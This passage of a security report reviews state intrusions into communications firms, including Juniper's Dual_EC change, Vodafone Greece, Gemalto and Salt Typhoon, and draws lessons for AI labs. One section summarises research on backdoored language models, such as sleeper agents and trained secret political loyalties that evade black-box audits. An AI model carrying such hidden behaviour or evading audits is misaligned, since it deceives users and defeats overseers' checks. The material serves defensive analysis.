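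Another set of NSA constants shows that suspicion alone can mislead. In 2000 NIST published a family of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of today's encryption uses, with starting values that the NSA had supplied without explanation. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that Dual_EC_DRBG gave cryptographers some reason to suspect a backdoor in these curves too. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the values to a standard random number function that somebody had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result, though the procedure yields about twice as many valid values as NIST published and nobody has explained how the NSA picked among them. The curves were under suspicion for years because outsiders could not prove they were clean,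 and outsiders had been similarly unable to prove that Dual_EC_DRBG was rigged.

### RSA's contract

RSA had a reputation for standing up to the NSA. In the 1990s it helped defeat a plan to require a special chip that would have let the government listen in on communications. In December 2013, Reuters reported that RSA had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in BSAFE (Menn, 2013, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*). The payment was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. BSAFE was a software toolkit that other companies built into their own products, so its defaults could spread to people who had never heard of RSA.

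Within days, RSA (2013) "categorically" denied having a secret contract to adopt "a known flawed random number generator". It confirmed that it had worked with the NSA and had made the generator its default in 2004, two years before NIST approved it. It did not deny taking the money, and said that it never discloses the details of customer engagements. On a close reading, RSA denied knowing about a flaw. This fits with several current and former employees telling Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as an advance. Most of the dozen he interviewed still thought RSA had been wrong to agree.

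RSA has a weaker claim to ignorance after 2007, because the warning was public by then. RSA says it relied on NIST to settle the matter. Princeton's CITP, a technology-policy centre, points out that RSA stopped shipping the generator as the default only after NIST advised against using it in September 2013. At least nine experts withdrew as speakers from RSA's next conference, according to ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). Reports of the deal's price and terms still rely on Menn's two unnamed sources.

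### The change in Juniper's firewalls

In 2004 Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, bought the firewall company NetScreen for $4 billion. NetScreen's devices controlled access to networks and ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. Customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS, the software on these devices.

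Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes this decision to the Defense Department, which allegedly made the generator a condition of some future contracts. Its sources were a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. According to the employees, Juniper knew of the suspected backdoor and some engineers were worried, but the company wanted to satisfy a big customer and NIST had approved the design. Reuters had already seen a 2016 message in which Juniper told a researcher that it had added the generator as a "customer requirement", but Juniper has never named the customer.

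As precautions, the company replaced the NSA's constant with its own and meant to pass the output through an older generator before using it. A programming error prevented the older generator from running, and the accredited laboratory that certified the software missed the error.

In 2012 somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced Juniper's constant with another, and Juniper sent the altered software to customers as an ordinary update. By April 2013 the code also contained a master password, disguised as debugging code, that gave full control of a device. Later that year, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that its own constant and the older generator protected them, but the constant had been replaced and the older generator had never worked as intended.

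On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. The company had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, according to Fortune (2015), which also cited a CNN report that the FBI was investigating. Juniper gave few details, so outsiders reconstructed the history from the software. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) compared dozens of published versions spanning nearly a decade and found that the change to the encryption consisted of a few replaced constants. The researchers also bought a Juniper device, installed software with a constant of their own and decrypted their own test connections. The test shows that anyone who held the secret number matching the constant in the altered software could have read customers' VPN traffic.

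Testing the output would not have revealed the switch, because the numbers looked just as random as before. Juniper shipped versions with the intruder's constant for more than three years. Its first repair only restored the old constant, and the company committed to removing the generator only after the press had covered the researchers' results.

### Who made the change

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden and other members of Congress, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed intrusions "believed to have been carried out by a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", without naming the state. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had concluded it was China, but would not describe the evidence. Bloomberg News named APT5, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had seen. MITRE's *APT5* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue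 of hacking groups, describes it as a China-based espionage group with a strong interest in network devices. China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence.

Two news organisations thus named China, possibly relying on some of the same sources. That makes China the most likely culprit, but nobody has published technical evidence that an outsider could check. Bloomberg News also dates the master password to 2014, whereas Checkoway and colleagues found it in software released in April 2013. This error doesn't overturn the attribution, but it is a reason to treat the rest of the leaked chronology with care.

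If that chronology is broadly right, Juniper had a chance to catch the intruders early. It noticed a break-in in 2012 and learned that someone had copied the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. The company took this for the theft of trade secrets and did not realise that the hackers soon came back, reached the server where Juniper prepared new releases and altered the code there. A frontier lab that finds evidence of stolen research files could make the same mistake and never check whether someone has also tampered with a model.

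### Did one state take over another's backdoor?

The evidence supports the conclusion that an intruder took a random number generator with a weakness that suited the NSA and adapted that weakness for their own use. The common summary, that China hijacked an NSA backdoor, goes further than the evidence.

Nobody outside has established that the NSA could ever exploit the generator against Juniper's customers. The agency would have needed the secret number for Juniper's own constant, and Juniper has not explained where that constant came from. If its engineers generated the constant at random and did not keep the secret number, the NSA had no working access for the intruder to take over. If somebody supplied the constant to them, the intruder may have taken over access that the NSA already had. In June 2020 Wyden and 15 other lawmakers asked how the generator had got into the product, according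 to *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Juniper answered that it relied heavily on NIST's standards. Reuters reported that the company had told Congress that a foreign government "converted the mechanism first created by the NSA", but Juniper's July letter does not mention the NSA.

Juniper's letter also states that Dual_EC_DRBG "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. That may well be true of how the hackers got in, but the generator mattered for what they could do once inside. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the shorter *Communications of the ACM* version of the 2016 paper, argues that an attacker who wants to add such access to a clean product must usually make extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. At Juniper, the hackers only had to replace constants.

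The master password weakens this argument a little, because it was a cruder addition to the same software and still stayed hidden for more than two and a half years. But someone using it had to log in to each device, which left a small record unless they deleted it. Reading traffic with the secret number required only a recording of the traffic and left no trace on the device. The hackers could probably have spied on Juniper's customers without Dual_EC_DRBG, but with a greater risk of being detected.

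How much traffic the attackers read is unknown. No victims have come forward, and Juniper warned customers that they had no way to find out whether their traffic had been decrypted. American agencies that used the firewalls were among those at risk. The NSA uses the term "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only it can exploit. The Juniper case is good evidence that others can also come to exploit such a weakness if they can edit the product.

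The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that a "lessons learned" report existed, but later said it could not find the report. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the agency must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a backdoor and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary starts to exploit it. The NSA would not describe these rules, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would have helped Juniper's customers.

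### A secret access arrangement at an AI lab

If a frontier lab secretly gave its home state a way to read selected customers' conversations, an intruder inside the lab could try to redirect that channel instead of building a new one. The lab's security staff might not object to the traffic, because they recognised it as an approved exception or because their managers had told them not to ask. Secrecy would also mean that few employees knew the arrangement well enough to notice a change. Lawful-intercept systems in phone networks, which let authorities tap calls under a warrant, have attracted intruders for similar reasons.

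Juniper sold devices and could not monitor the traffic that passed through them, but a lab answers its customers from servers that it runs or rents, so it can record who uses a channel and how much data leaves. A foreign state would have to keep getting data out of those servers, which gives the lab more chances to notice. A channel that carries only conversations would not expose the weights, but one that gave officials broad rights on the serving machines might, because those machines also hold the model.

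An agency would probably also need different inducements, because ten million dollars was a lot to a division of RSA but would hardly matter to a leading lab. The pressure that Juniper's employees described could still work, since a government can make special access a condition of a large contract, and the request may look like a technical requirement. The lab's engineers would then need the authority to refuse, which Juniper's apparently lacked.

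Labs are also exposed as customers, as Juniper's were, because they need firewalls and VPNs to connect their offices and data centres. State hackers still target the makers of such equipment. In October 2025 the American security company F5 disclosed that a nation-state had kept "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems and had taken source code and details of unfixed flaws. People familiar with the matter blamed China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025). A flaw in a firewall could give attackers initial access to a lab's network, though stealing terabytes of weights would take further steps.

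### Altered models that pass inspection

An altered AI model can also pass its tests, though for a different reason. Juniper's software never produced output that looked wrong, while a model with hidden behaviour produces bad output only in situations that a tester may never think to try. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that *sleeper agents*, models that behave well until they encounter a particular cue, pass standard safety evaluations. The cue can be as ordinary as the current year.

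Checkoway and colleagues could find the change in ScreenOS because they had earlier versions to compare and the difference was small. A lab can similarly check a finished model's file against a trusted copy. This doesn't help if the tampering happened during training, because no clean copy exists. Comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't help much either, since retraining may change most of its billions of weights and no one can tell what each change does.

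Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well outsiders can detect a model that secretly favours someone. They trained three small versions of Qwen, an openly published model, to favour one politician by encouraging users towards extreme acts in certain circumstances. The models did so about 70% of the time in those circumstances and at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations without them.

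The auditors could talk to the models but not inspect their internals. They tried five questioning techniques and found nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they were also told what triggered it. When they knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and many combinations of technique and model still scored zero. An automated auditing agent could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals unless it was given almost all the details of the loyalty in advance. A government that suspects a particular rival would therefore be only slightly more likely to detect a secret loyalty than one with no suspect.

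Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated samples of the data found harmful examples even when they were a small share of it, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell. The examples encouraged violence and sabotage, which makes them easier to spot than a subtle bias would be. Usually only the developer can make this check, so it offers little to customers who don't trust the developer. The models were also far smaller than those of frontier labs.

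Auditors who can examine a model's internal activity have more evidence. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier experiments in which such methods recovered hidden objectives that direct questioning never revealed. Simple detectors have also identified some sleeper agents, but it is unclear whether they would work on a model trained to evade them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that most detectors also rely on assumptions about the kind of behaviour they are meant to find. One exception is Trigger in the Haystack, a 2026 scanner that recovers a backdoor's cue from training examples the model has memorised. It can only find backdoors that came from poisoned training data that the model memorised.

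## Break-ins at phone networks and encrypted-phone firms

The intruders at Juniper altered a product that customers ran on their own premises. A phone company keeps its most sensitive equipment in its own buildings, and anyone who gets into that equipment can take calls, messages or keys without the company's help or knowledge. Intelligence agencies have broken into phone networks and at least one of their suppliers in this way, and police forces later did much the same to firms whose encrypted phones were popular with criminals.

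### Vodafone Greece

From August 2004 to March 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of around 100 Vodafone Greece customers. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, senior naval staff, peace activists and a US embassy employee. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis) reconstructs the operation from depositions to a Greek parliamentary committee, technical documents and interviews, making this the best documented of the phone-network cases.

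Calls in a mobile network pass through exchanges, large computers that connect one line to another. Encryption protects the radio link between a handset and the nearest base station, but calls then cross the operator's core network unencrypted, so an exchange can copy them. Manufacturers build in this ability for the police. When the police bring a warrant, the operator's staff enter the phone number in a management program, and the exchange sends a copy of each call to a police line. The program lists the taps staff have requested and the exchange lists the taps that are running, so an auditor can compare the lists to find unauthorised taps.

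In early 2003, a software upgrade from Ericsson, the Swedish maker of Vodafone's exchanges, added the copying function of this lawful-intercept system, but Vodafone had not bought the management program. Its exchanges could therefore tap anyone, but the company lacked the tool that normally records who asked for a tap.

In the days before the Athens Olympics opened, the intruders installed their own software in three exchanges. It started taps directly and sent the copied calls to 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered over the summer. The software hid its list of targets from the rest of the exchange's system and hid itself from routine checks. How the intruders first got in is unknown. Help from an employee would have made the early stages much easier, but the investigators found no conclusive evidence of it.

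The break-in was discovered because the intruders made a faulty update to their software on 24 January 2005, which stopped text messages from another phone company from arriving. The exchange reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers searched the copies of its memory that the exchange regularly saved. They found the list of tapped numbers and then the program, which was about 6,500 lines of code. The information needed to discover the taps had been available for months, but nobody had had a reason to look for it.

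Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March, and four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that the removal warned the perpetrators and prevented the police from locating the listening phones. Their timeline weakens this argument a little, because those phones made no calls after 4 March, so the perpetrators may already have known about the discovery. Vodafone's handling of its records harmed the investigation more clearly. While the investigation was under way, the company upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs, which it had not backed up. It also destroyed the visitors' books for the relevant period on their normal schedule. The exchange had kept its transaction logs for only five days, because the space was needed for billing data. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million in December 2006.

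Nobody has established who was responsible. The head of network planning at Vodafone Greece was found hanged in his apartment the day after the removal order, and investigators have not connected his death to the taps. People in Greece had the skills to do it, since an Athens company had written much of the exchange software for Ericsson. The United States is also under suspicion. A Greek prosecutor later issued an arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, according to a headline collected by Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking. State involvement is probable but unproven, since a warrant is only an accusation.

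### Belgacom

The culprit is much clearer in the Belgian case. Belgacom, now called Proximus, is Belgium's largest telecommunications company, and the Belgian government owns most of it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, broke into it even though both countries belonged to NATO and, at the time, the European Union. A Belgacom subsidiary handled calls and emails to and from the Middle East, North Africa and South America. Belgacom's customers also included NATO, the European Commission and the European Parliament. GCHQ's motive is not known for certain, but it may have been after their communications.

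GCHQ chose three engineers who had access to sensitive parts of the network and lured them to a fake LinkedIn site, which infected their computers. It took their credentials and used them to reach the most protected systems in stages between January and December 2011, according to The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018). There it tapped links that carried customers' mobile internet traffic. GCHQ called the operation "hugely successful" in internal reports. The Belgian investigators never learned exactly what GCHQ had taken, because the malware packed the stolen data in encrypted files they could not fully open. The malware also sent the data out during business hours, when the transfers blended in with normal traffic.

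As in Athens, a malfunction exposed the intrusion. One of Belgacom's email servers began to fail in the summer of 2012, and staff treated it as a routine fault. When the trouble returned in June 2013, the company's security experts investigated further and found the malware. It erased itself in late August, but investigators had already copied it. If the intrusion began in January 2011, it lasted almost two and a half years. According to a 2013 article quoted by Statewatch, the intruders had access for "at least three years", which would mean an earlier start.

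Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by Der Spiegel in September 2013 identified GCHQ as the attacker. Britain has never acknowledged the operation. The police found that the malware contained the names of a hacking tool that GCHQ and the NSA used, and they traced payments for some of the intruders' servers to prepaid cards bought in Britain. Belgian prosecutors also found that the malware had communicated with three internet addresses owned by a British company, according to a newspaper report relayed by Security Affairs' *The Belgacom hack was the work of the UK GCHQ intelligence agency*. These clues are circumstantial and known publicly only through the press, but together with the documents they leave little doubt that GCHQ was responsible.

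Britain faced few consequences. The British Home Office refused to cooperate, and Europol, the EU's police agency, declined to help investigate a member state. Belgian prosecutors were reluctant to provoke a diplomatic row, and by 2018 the investigators expected the case to close without charges. Belgacom, which had first said there was no sign of any effect on customers, had to replace thousands of computers and committed more than $55 million to better security.

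Britain hacked Belgacom even though Belgium was an ally, and it faced almost no consequences when it was caught. An AI lab that ranks threats by how hostile each government is might therefore rank Britain or another ally too low.

### Gemalto

Gemalto, a Dutch-registered company that now belongs to the French group Thales, was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, the small chips that identify a phone to its network. Each SIM holds a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy so that its network can recognise the phone and encrypt the radio link. An eavesdropper who has the key can decrypt calls recorded from that link. Gemalto produced about two billion cards a year for some 450 phone companies and had to send each company files containing the keys to its cards. These files were small but could be used to decrypt the calls of a great many people.

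In February 2015, The Intercept (2015) reported that, according to more documents from Snowden, GCHQ and the NSA had sought such files. The agencies searched the emails of employees at SIM makers, phone companies and equipment manufacturers for technical terms that indicated a transfer of keys, then tried to intercept the files in transit. Many companies sent them by email or ordinary file transfer with weak encryption or none. In one two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys by monitoring just six email addresses. According to one document, the technique had failed against networks in Pakistan, possibly because they used a more secure transfer method.

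In a separate slide, GCHQ said that malware planted on several Gemalto computers had given it access to the company, and added, "We believe we have their entire network."

Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) published its own findings and accepted that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened". It had noticed an attempt to spy on the office network of a French site in June 2010, and a month later somebody had sent a phone company infected emails that appeared to come from Gemalto. It had countered both attacks without knowing who was behind them. But it said that the intruders had reached only the office networks, where it stored no keys, and that a massive theft from Gemalto was impossible. It also said that it had used secure transfers with nearly all customers by 2010, and that stolen keys would work only against older, second-generation phones.

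Gemalto was right that much of the leaked material was not about its own cards. GCHQ counted about 300,000 stolen keys from Somalia, but Gemalto had never sold cards to the Somali phone company concerned. One leaked document attributes only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges to SIM suppliers. The headline figures therefore describe a campaign against an industry and don't show how many of Gemalto's keys the agencies got.

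The reassurance about the company's inner network is harder to accept in full. Gemalto had a strong commercial reason to calm its customers, and it spent only about a week looking for traces that a skilled intruder would have left four or five years earlier. Its claim that newer phones were safe also fits poorly with the view of Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who told The Intercept that agencies would need exactly these keys for third- and fourth-generation networks. On the published evidence, GCHQ stole keys in transit from somebody and probably penetrated part of Gemalto, but the only evidence that it ever had the "entire network" is one boastful slide.

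Among the phone-network cases, the Gemalto case most resembles the theft of model weights, because in both the thief needs to copy a file only once. Gemalto detected two attacks and dealt with them, but learned of the operation they were probably part of only through a leak almost five years later.

### Salt Typhoon

The largest known campaign against phone networks became public in autumn 2024. Security companies call the hackers Salt Typhoon, and the US government says they work for China. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the hackers breached at least nine major American telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

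On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), said the hackers had stolen records of customers' calls and read the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. According to CISA, the hackers had also copied some of the information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. A list of such requests would show a foreign state which of its agents the Americans were watching. The Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that the hackers had reached the systems companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The agencies' statement is consistent with that report but does not confirm it, because a company might keep information about requests in other systems.

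In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025). It dates the hacking to at least 2021 and links it to three named Chinese companies that supply services to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. The hackers concentrated on the large routers at the core of telecommunications networks and often altered them to keep access. They also spread through trusted connections between providers. According to the advisory, this activity only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, so the 2021 date may not apply to every victim.

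The hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws that the victims could have patched, and the agencies had not seen them use any zero-days. In RAND's terms, one of the more capable classes of attacker got in through gaps that a firm at SL2 should have closed. The hackers may still have had better tools, since they had no reason to use a zero-day when an old flaw would work. The agencies also admit that they know too little about how the hackers first entered many of the networks.

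Each official count of the campaign was larger than the last. According to FBI figures in SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign* (2025), it had targeted more than 200 American companies and reached 80 countries by August 2025. These totals include hotels, transport companies and others outside telecommunications, and some of the targeted companies may not have been breached.

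Most victims apparently did not find the hackers themselves. The FBI identified the activity and notified the affected companies, according to its first joint statement with CISA. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that T-Mobile's security staff, by contrast, searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024, traced it to a machine in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and physically cut the cable. T-Mobile largely avoided the losses that other companies suffered. In their December 2024 advice, CISA and its partners likewise emphasised better visibility into networks, along with stronger protection of the equipment.

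It is uncertain whether the hackers have gone. In August 2026 a US House of Representatives committee found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States, despite earlier orders meant to push them out. One of their networks appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). The committee's report had support from both parties (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). Chinese experts quoted by the state-owned Global Times replied that it lacked a factual basis and misunderstood how global communications work (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). They have a point about the routes, because internet traffic crosses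 many networks whose owners know nothing about its contents. But the attribution of the hacking doesn't depend on this finding, since 13 governments had already signed the joint advisory.

Gallagher also reports that a study commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, and that the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and so prevent the hacks. He may be right, but standards would have helped only if they had forced companies to fix ordinary flaws in their routers as well as the study's best-known concern, an old signalling system through which phone companies exchange information about calls. One former official told Gallagher that the hackers had used that system for some early reconnaissance, but that official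 and a second one said the hackers had not got in through it.

### EncroChat and Sky ECC

Police forces have also broken into communications firms and have had to explain far more about it. EncroChat sold modified Android phones that could exchange encrypted messages only with one another and wiped themselves when the owner entered a special PIN. A phone cost about €1,000 and a six-month subscription €1,500. The firm had roughly 60,000 users.

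French gendarmes traced EncroChat's servers to a data centre in Roubaix, in northern France. The phones encrypted messages before sending them, so copying the traffic at the servers would not have let the gendarmes read them. With a French court's permission, they used the servers to put software on the phones. From 1 April 2020 the software copied the messages already stored on each phone, and then the new ones. France shared the messages with the Netherlands, Britain and other countries.

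EncroChat noticed the intrusion within about two months. According to a person connected to the firm who spoke to the news site Motherboard, users complained in May that the wipe function had stopped working. The firm examined one of the phones, found the malware and sent out an update, but the intruders came back with a new version. On the night of 12 June EncroChat told its users that it could no longer guarantee their security and advised them to throw their phones away. By then the police had already collected the messages they wanted. In June 2023 Europol and Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reported that the operation had collected 115 million conversations and led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of almost €900 million in assets.

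Many EncroChat customers moved to Sky ECC, a service with about 170,000 users run by the Canadian company Sky Global. French, Belgian and Dutch investigators had been collecting encrypted traffic at its servers, also in Roubaix, since 2019, but at first they could not read it. They later obtained the means to decrypt it, and from mid-February 2021 they followed the messages of about 70,000 users in real time. On 9 March 2021 the police revealed the operation by carrying out some 200 searches in Belgium alone, where they arrested 48 people that day. Belgian officials said investigators had collected about a billion messages and decrypted roughly half. Sky Global at first denied that anyone had broken into its system and blamed a fake version of its app. Some customers then switched to ANOM, which the FBI was running.

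Defendants have challenged the evidence in many countries, mostly without success. They mainly complain that France classified the technique as a defence secret, so outsiders cannot check how the police obtained the messages or whether they are complete. France's Constitutional Council accepted this secrecy in April 2022. English law generally bars prosecutors from using intercepted calls and messages at trial, but the Court of Appeal ruled in February 2021 that juries could see the EncroChat messages because the software had taken them from the phones' memory and not while they were being transmitted. In March 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the messages as evidence of serious crimes. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in June 2023, for both services, that Dutch judges should trust the French courts on whether the French operation was lawful, though defendants could still dispute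 the reliability of the data.

The most important ruling for the EU as a whole came from its Court of Justice, which held on 30 April 2024 that a prosecutor may request such data from another member state without first asking a judge, if a prosecutor could do so in a similar domestic case. The court also held that a criminal court must disregard the data if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict. In October 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected two complaints from men prosecuted in Britain because they had not first tried the remedies available in France. It therefore did not decide whether the operation had violated their rights.

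Similar operations followed, and the services became smaller:

- Exclu had about 3,000 users. Dutch police read its messages for five months before arresting more than 40 people in February 2023.
- Ghost had several thousand users. Australian police altered the updates that its administrator sent to the phones, and the agencies involved announced 51 arrests in September 2024.
- Matrix (unrelated to the open messaging standard of that name) had at least 8,000 accounts. Dutch and French police read 2.3 million messages over three months and closed it in December 2024.

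Judges approved operations against entire encrypted-phone services when the police could argue that most of their users were criminals. A similar order against an AI lab with hundreds of millions of ordinary users would be much harder to justify. But a French court had power over EncroChat's and Sky ECC's servers because they were in France, regardless of whether the companies were French. Labs that serve customers from rented data centres abroad give each host government some of the same legal power, and sometimes put a copy of the weights within its reach.

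### Where the intruders went

In every case, the attackers preferred a shared system to individual targets, even when they wanted only a few people's messages.

| Case | Point of access | What came together there | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece | Telephone exchanges | Calls across the core network | Parliamentary inquiry |
| Belgacom | Engineers' accounts, then core systems | International and mobile data traffic | Leaked documents and forensic traces |
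| Gemalto | Staff emails and key transfers | SIM keys for whole batches of phones | Leaked documents, partly accepted by the firm |
| Salt Typhoon | Core routers | Traffic and call records of many providers' customers | Official statements |
| EncroChat, Sky ECC | Servers in France | Messages, or a path to every phone | Court records and police statements |

Some of this pattern follows from how the cases were chosen. A comparison of communications firms mostly includes firms that handle many people's messages, and it leaves out agencies that hack one person's phone. But the intruders also looked for the most central point once they were inside. At Vodafone Greece, they wanted to tap about 100 phones and did it by taking over the exchanges, which left nothing on the handsets for the victims to find. At Belgacom, they hacked three engineers' computers only to reach the core of the network.

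The second pattern is that intruders exploited access built for authorised use. The lawful-intercept function in Athens could already copy any call, so the intruders only had to operate it without leaving the usual records. At EncroChat and Ghost, police used the channel through which the operator managed or updated customers' phones. Even in the Gemalto case, the keys were exposed because SIM makers had to give them to phone companies.

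The evidence that intruders have compromised intercept systems is weaker than the systems' reputation suggests. Vodafone Greece is the only one of these cases in which investigators have shown step by step how someone used such a system against the people it was supposed to protect. In the Salt Typhoon case, officials have confirmed that hackers took information about court-ordered surveillance, but the claim that they entered the wiretap systems still depends on press reports. Two cases are enough to treat these systems as likely targets, but not to estimate how often intruders succeed.

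Several other lessons also rest on only one or two cases. Only the Gemalto documents describe the systematic theft of keys in transit. The attackers carefully chose which employees to target at both Belgacom and Gemalto, but GCHQ led both operations and the same leaked archive describes them, so they are better evidence of one agency's habits than of what states do in general. Sky ECC is the only case here in which investigators are known to have stored a large amount of encrypted traffic and found a way to read it later. That one example is still a reason for a lab to treat the theft of an encrypted copy of its weights as serious, since the thief could keep the copy and obtain the key later.

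A frontier lab similarly concentrates data and access in a few places. Its serving clusters hold the weights and process customers' conversations in readable form. A few administrators can reach many machines at once, and the lab has to send the weights to each new data centre it opens. Labs also have tools that let some employees read conversations, for example to investigate misuse or answer a court order. An intruder who controlled such a tool could search the conversations of any customer it covered and would look much like an employee doing routine work.

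## Access through staff and through secret legal orders

Sometimes a real employee misuses such a tool. American prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of looking up users' private details in 2014 and 2015 for Saudi Arabia, which wanted to identify its critics. A government may not need a recruit or a break-in if it can serve the company with a secret order that managers must carry out.

### Two employees at Twitter

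Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, and his job included helping influential users deal with impostors. His dealings with the Saudis grew out of ordinary requests for such help. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026), an employee of MiSK, Prince Mohammed bin Salman's foundation, wrote to him about a fake account and mentioned his "arrangement" with a Mr Binasaker, an aide to the prince. In December 2014 Binasaker met Abouammo at a Twitter meeting in London and gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, a widely followed account that accused Saudi rulers of corruption.

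According to the Star-Telegram, prosecutors said Abouammo gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents in return for the watch and two payments of $100,000. *SCOTUS* (2026), a summary for public defenders, puts the payments at $300,000.

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, joined Twitter in August 2013 as an engineer who kept the site running. According to the criminal complaint quoted in WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*, he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users without authorisation between 21 May and 18 November 2015. One of these users was Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident who later became close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of the usernames. If the complaint is right, the Saudi government was using both the official channel and a recruited engineer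 to find the same people.

Twitter apparently learned of this from Western intelligence officials, who warned the company in late 2015, according to a 2018 New York Times report. Managers confronted Alzabarah in December 2015 and suspended him, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Twitter then told a few dozen users that a state might have targeted their accounts. The FBI did not question Abouammo until October 2018, at his home in Seattle. During the interview he created a false invoice on his computer to pass the payments off as consulting fees.

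Prosecutors charged both men in November 2019, along with an alleged go-between, Ahmed Almutairi. They alleged in the complaint that Almutairi recruited both employees (Burnson, 2019), but the later court record shows that Abouammo dealt with Binasaker directly. Alzabarah and Almutairi have not stood trial, so no jury has tested the claims against them.

Abouammo did stand trial, and in August 2022 a San Francisco jury found him guilty on six of 11 counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). An appeals court upheld the conviction in December 2024 but threw out his 42-month sentence because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*). He left prison in June 2025. A year later the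 Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have brought the false-invoice charge in Seattle, where he made the invoice, and not in California (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, but its ruling does not affect the jury's finding that he acted for Saudi Arabia.

A Saudi dissident sued Twitter for negligence, but the claim was dismissed, and in December 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider the dismissal, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Denies Saudi Dissident Rehearing Over Hacked Twitter Account* (2024).

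Neither man held a senior post, and some junior staff at labs may also be able to open many more conversations than their work requires. Prosecutors have brought cases against insiders at AI and chip companies too, though mostly over trade secrets.

### The locked room at AT&T

In early 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that was suing AT&T. The documents described equipment installed in 2003 at an AT&T building in San Francisco. Splitters on the fibre-optic cables copied the internet traffic and sent the copy to a locked room, 641A. Klein had worked on the connections. He said that only one technician, whom the NSA had cleared, could enter the room.

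The documents are good evidence that AT&T copied traffic on a large scale. They are weaker evidence of what the NSA kept, because Klein never saw the equipment in the room operating. A federal judge made the same criticism of his evidence in 2015, in a later suit against the government.

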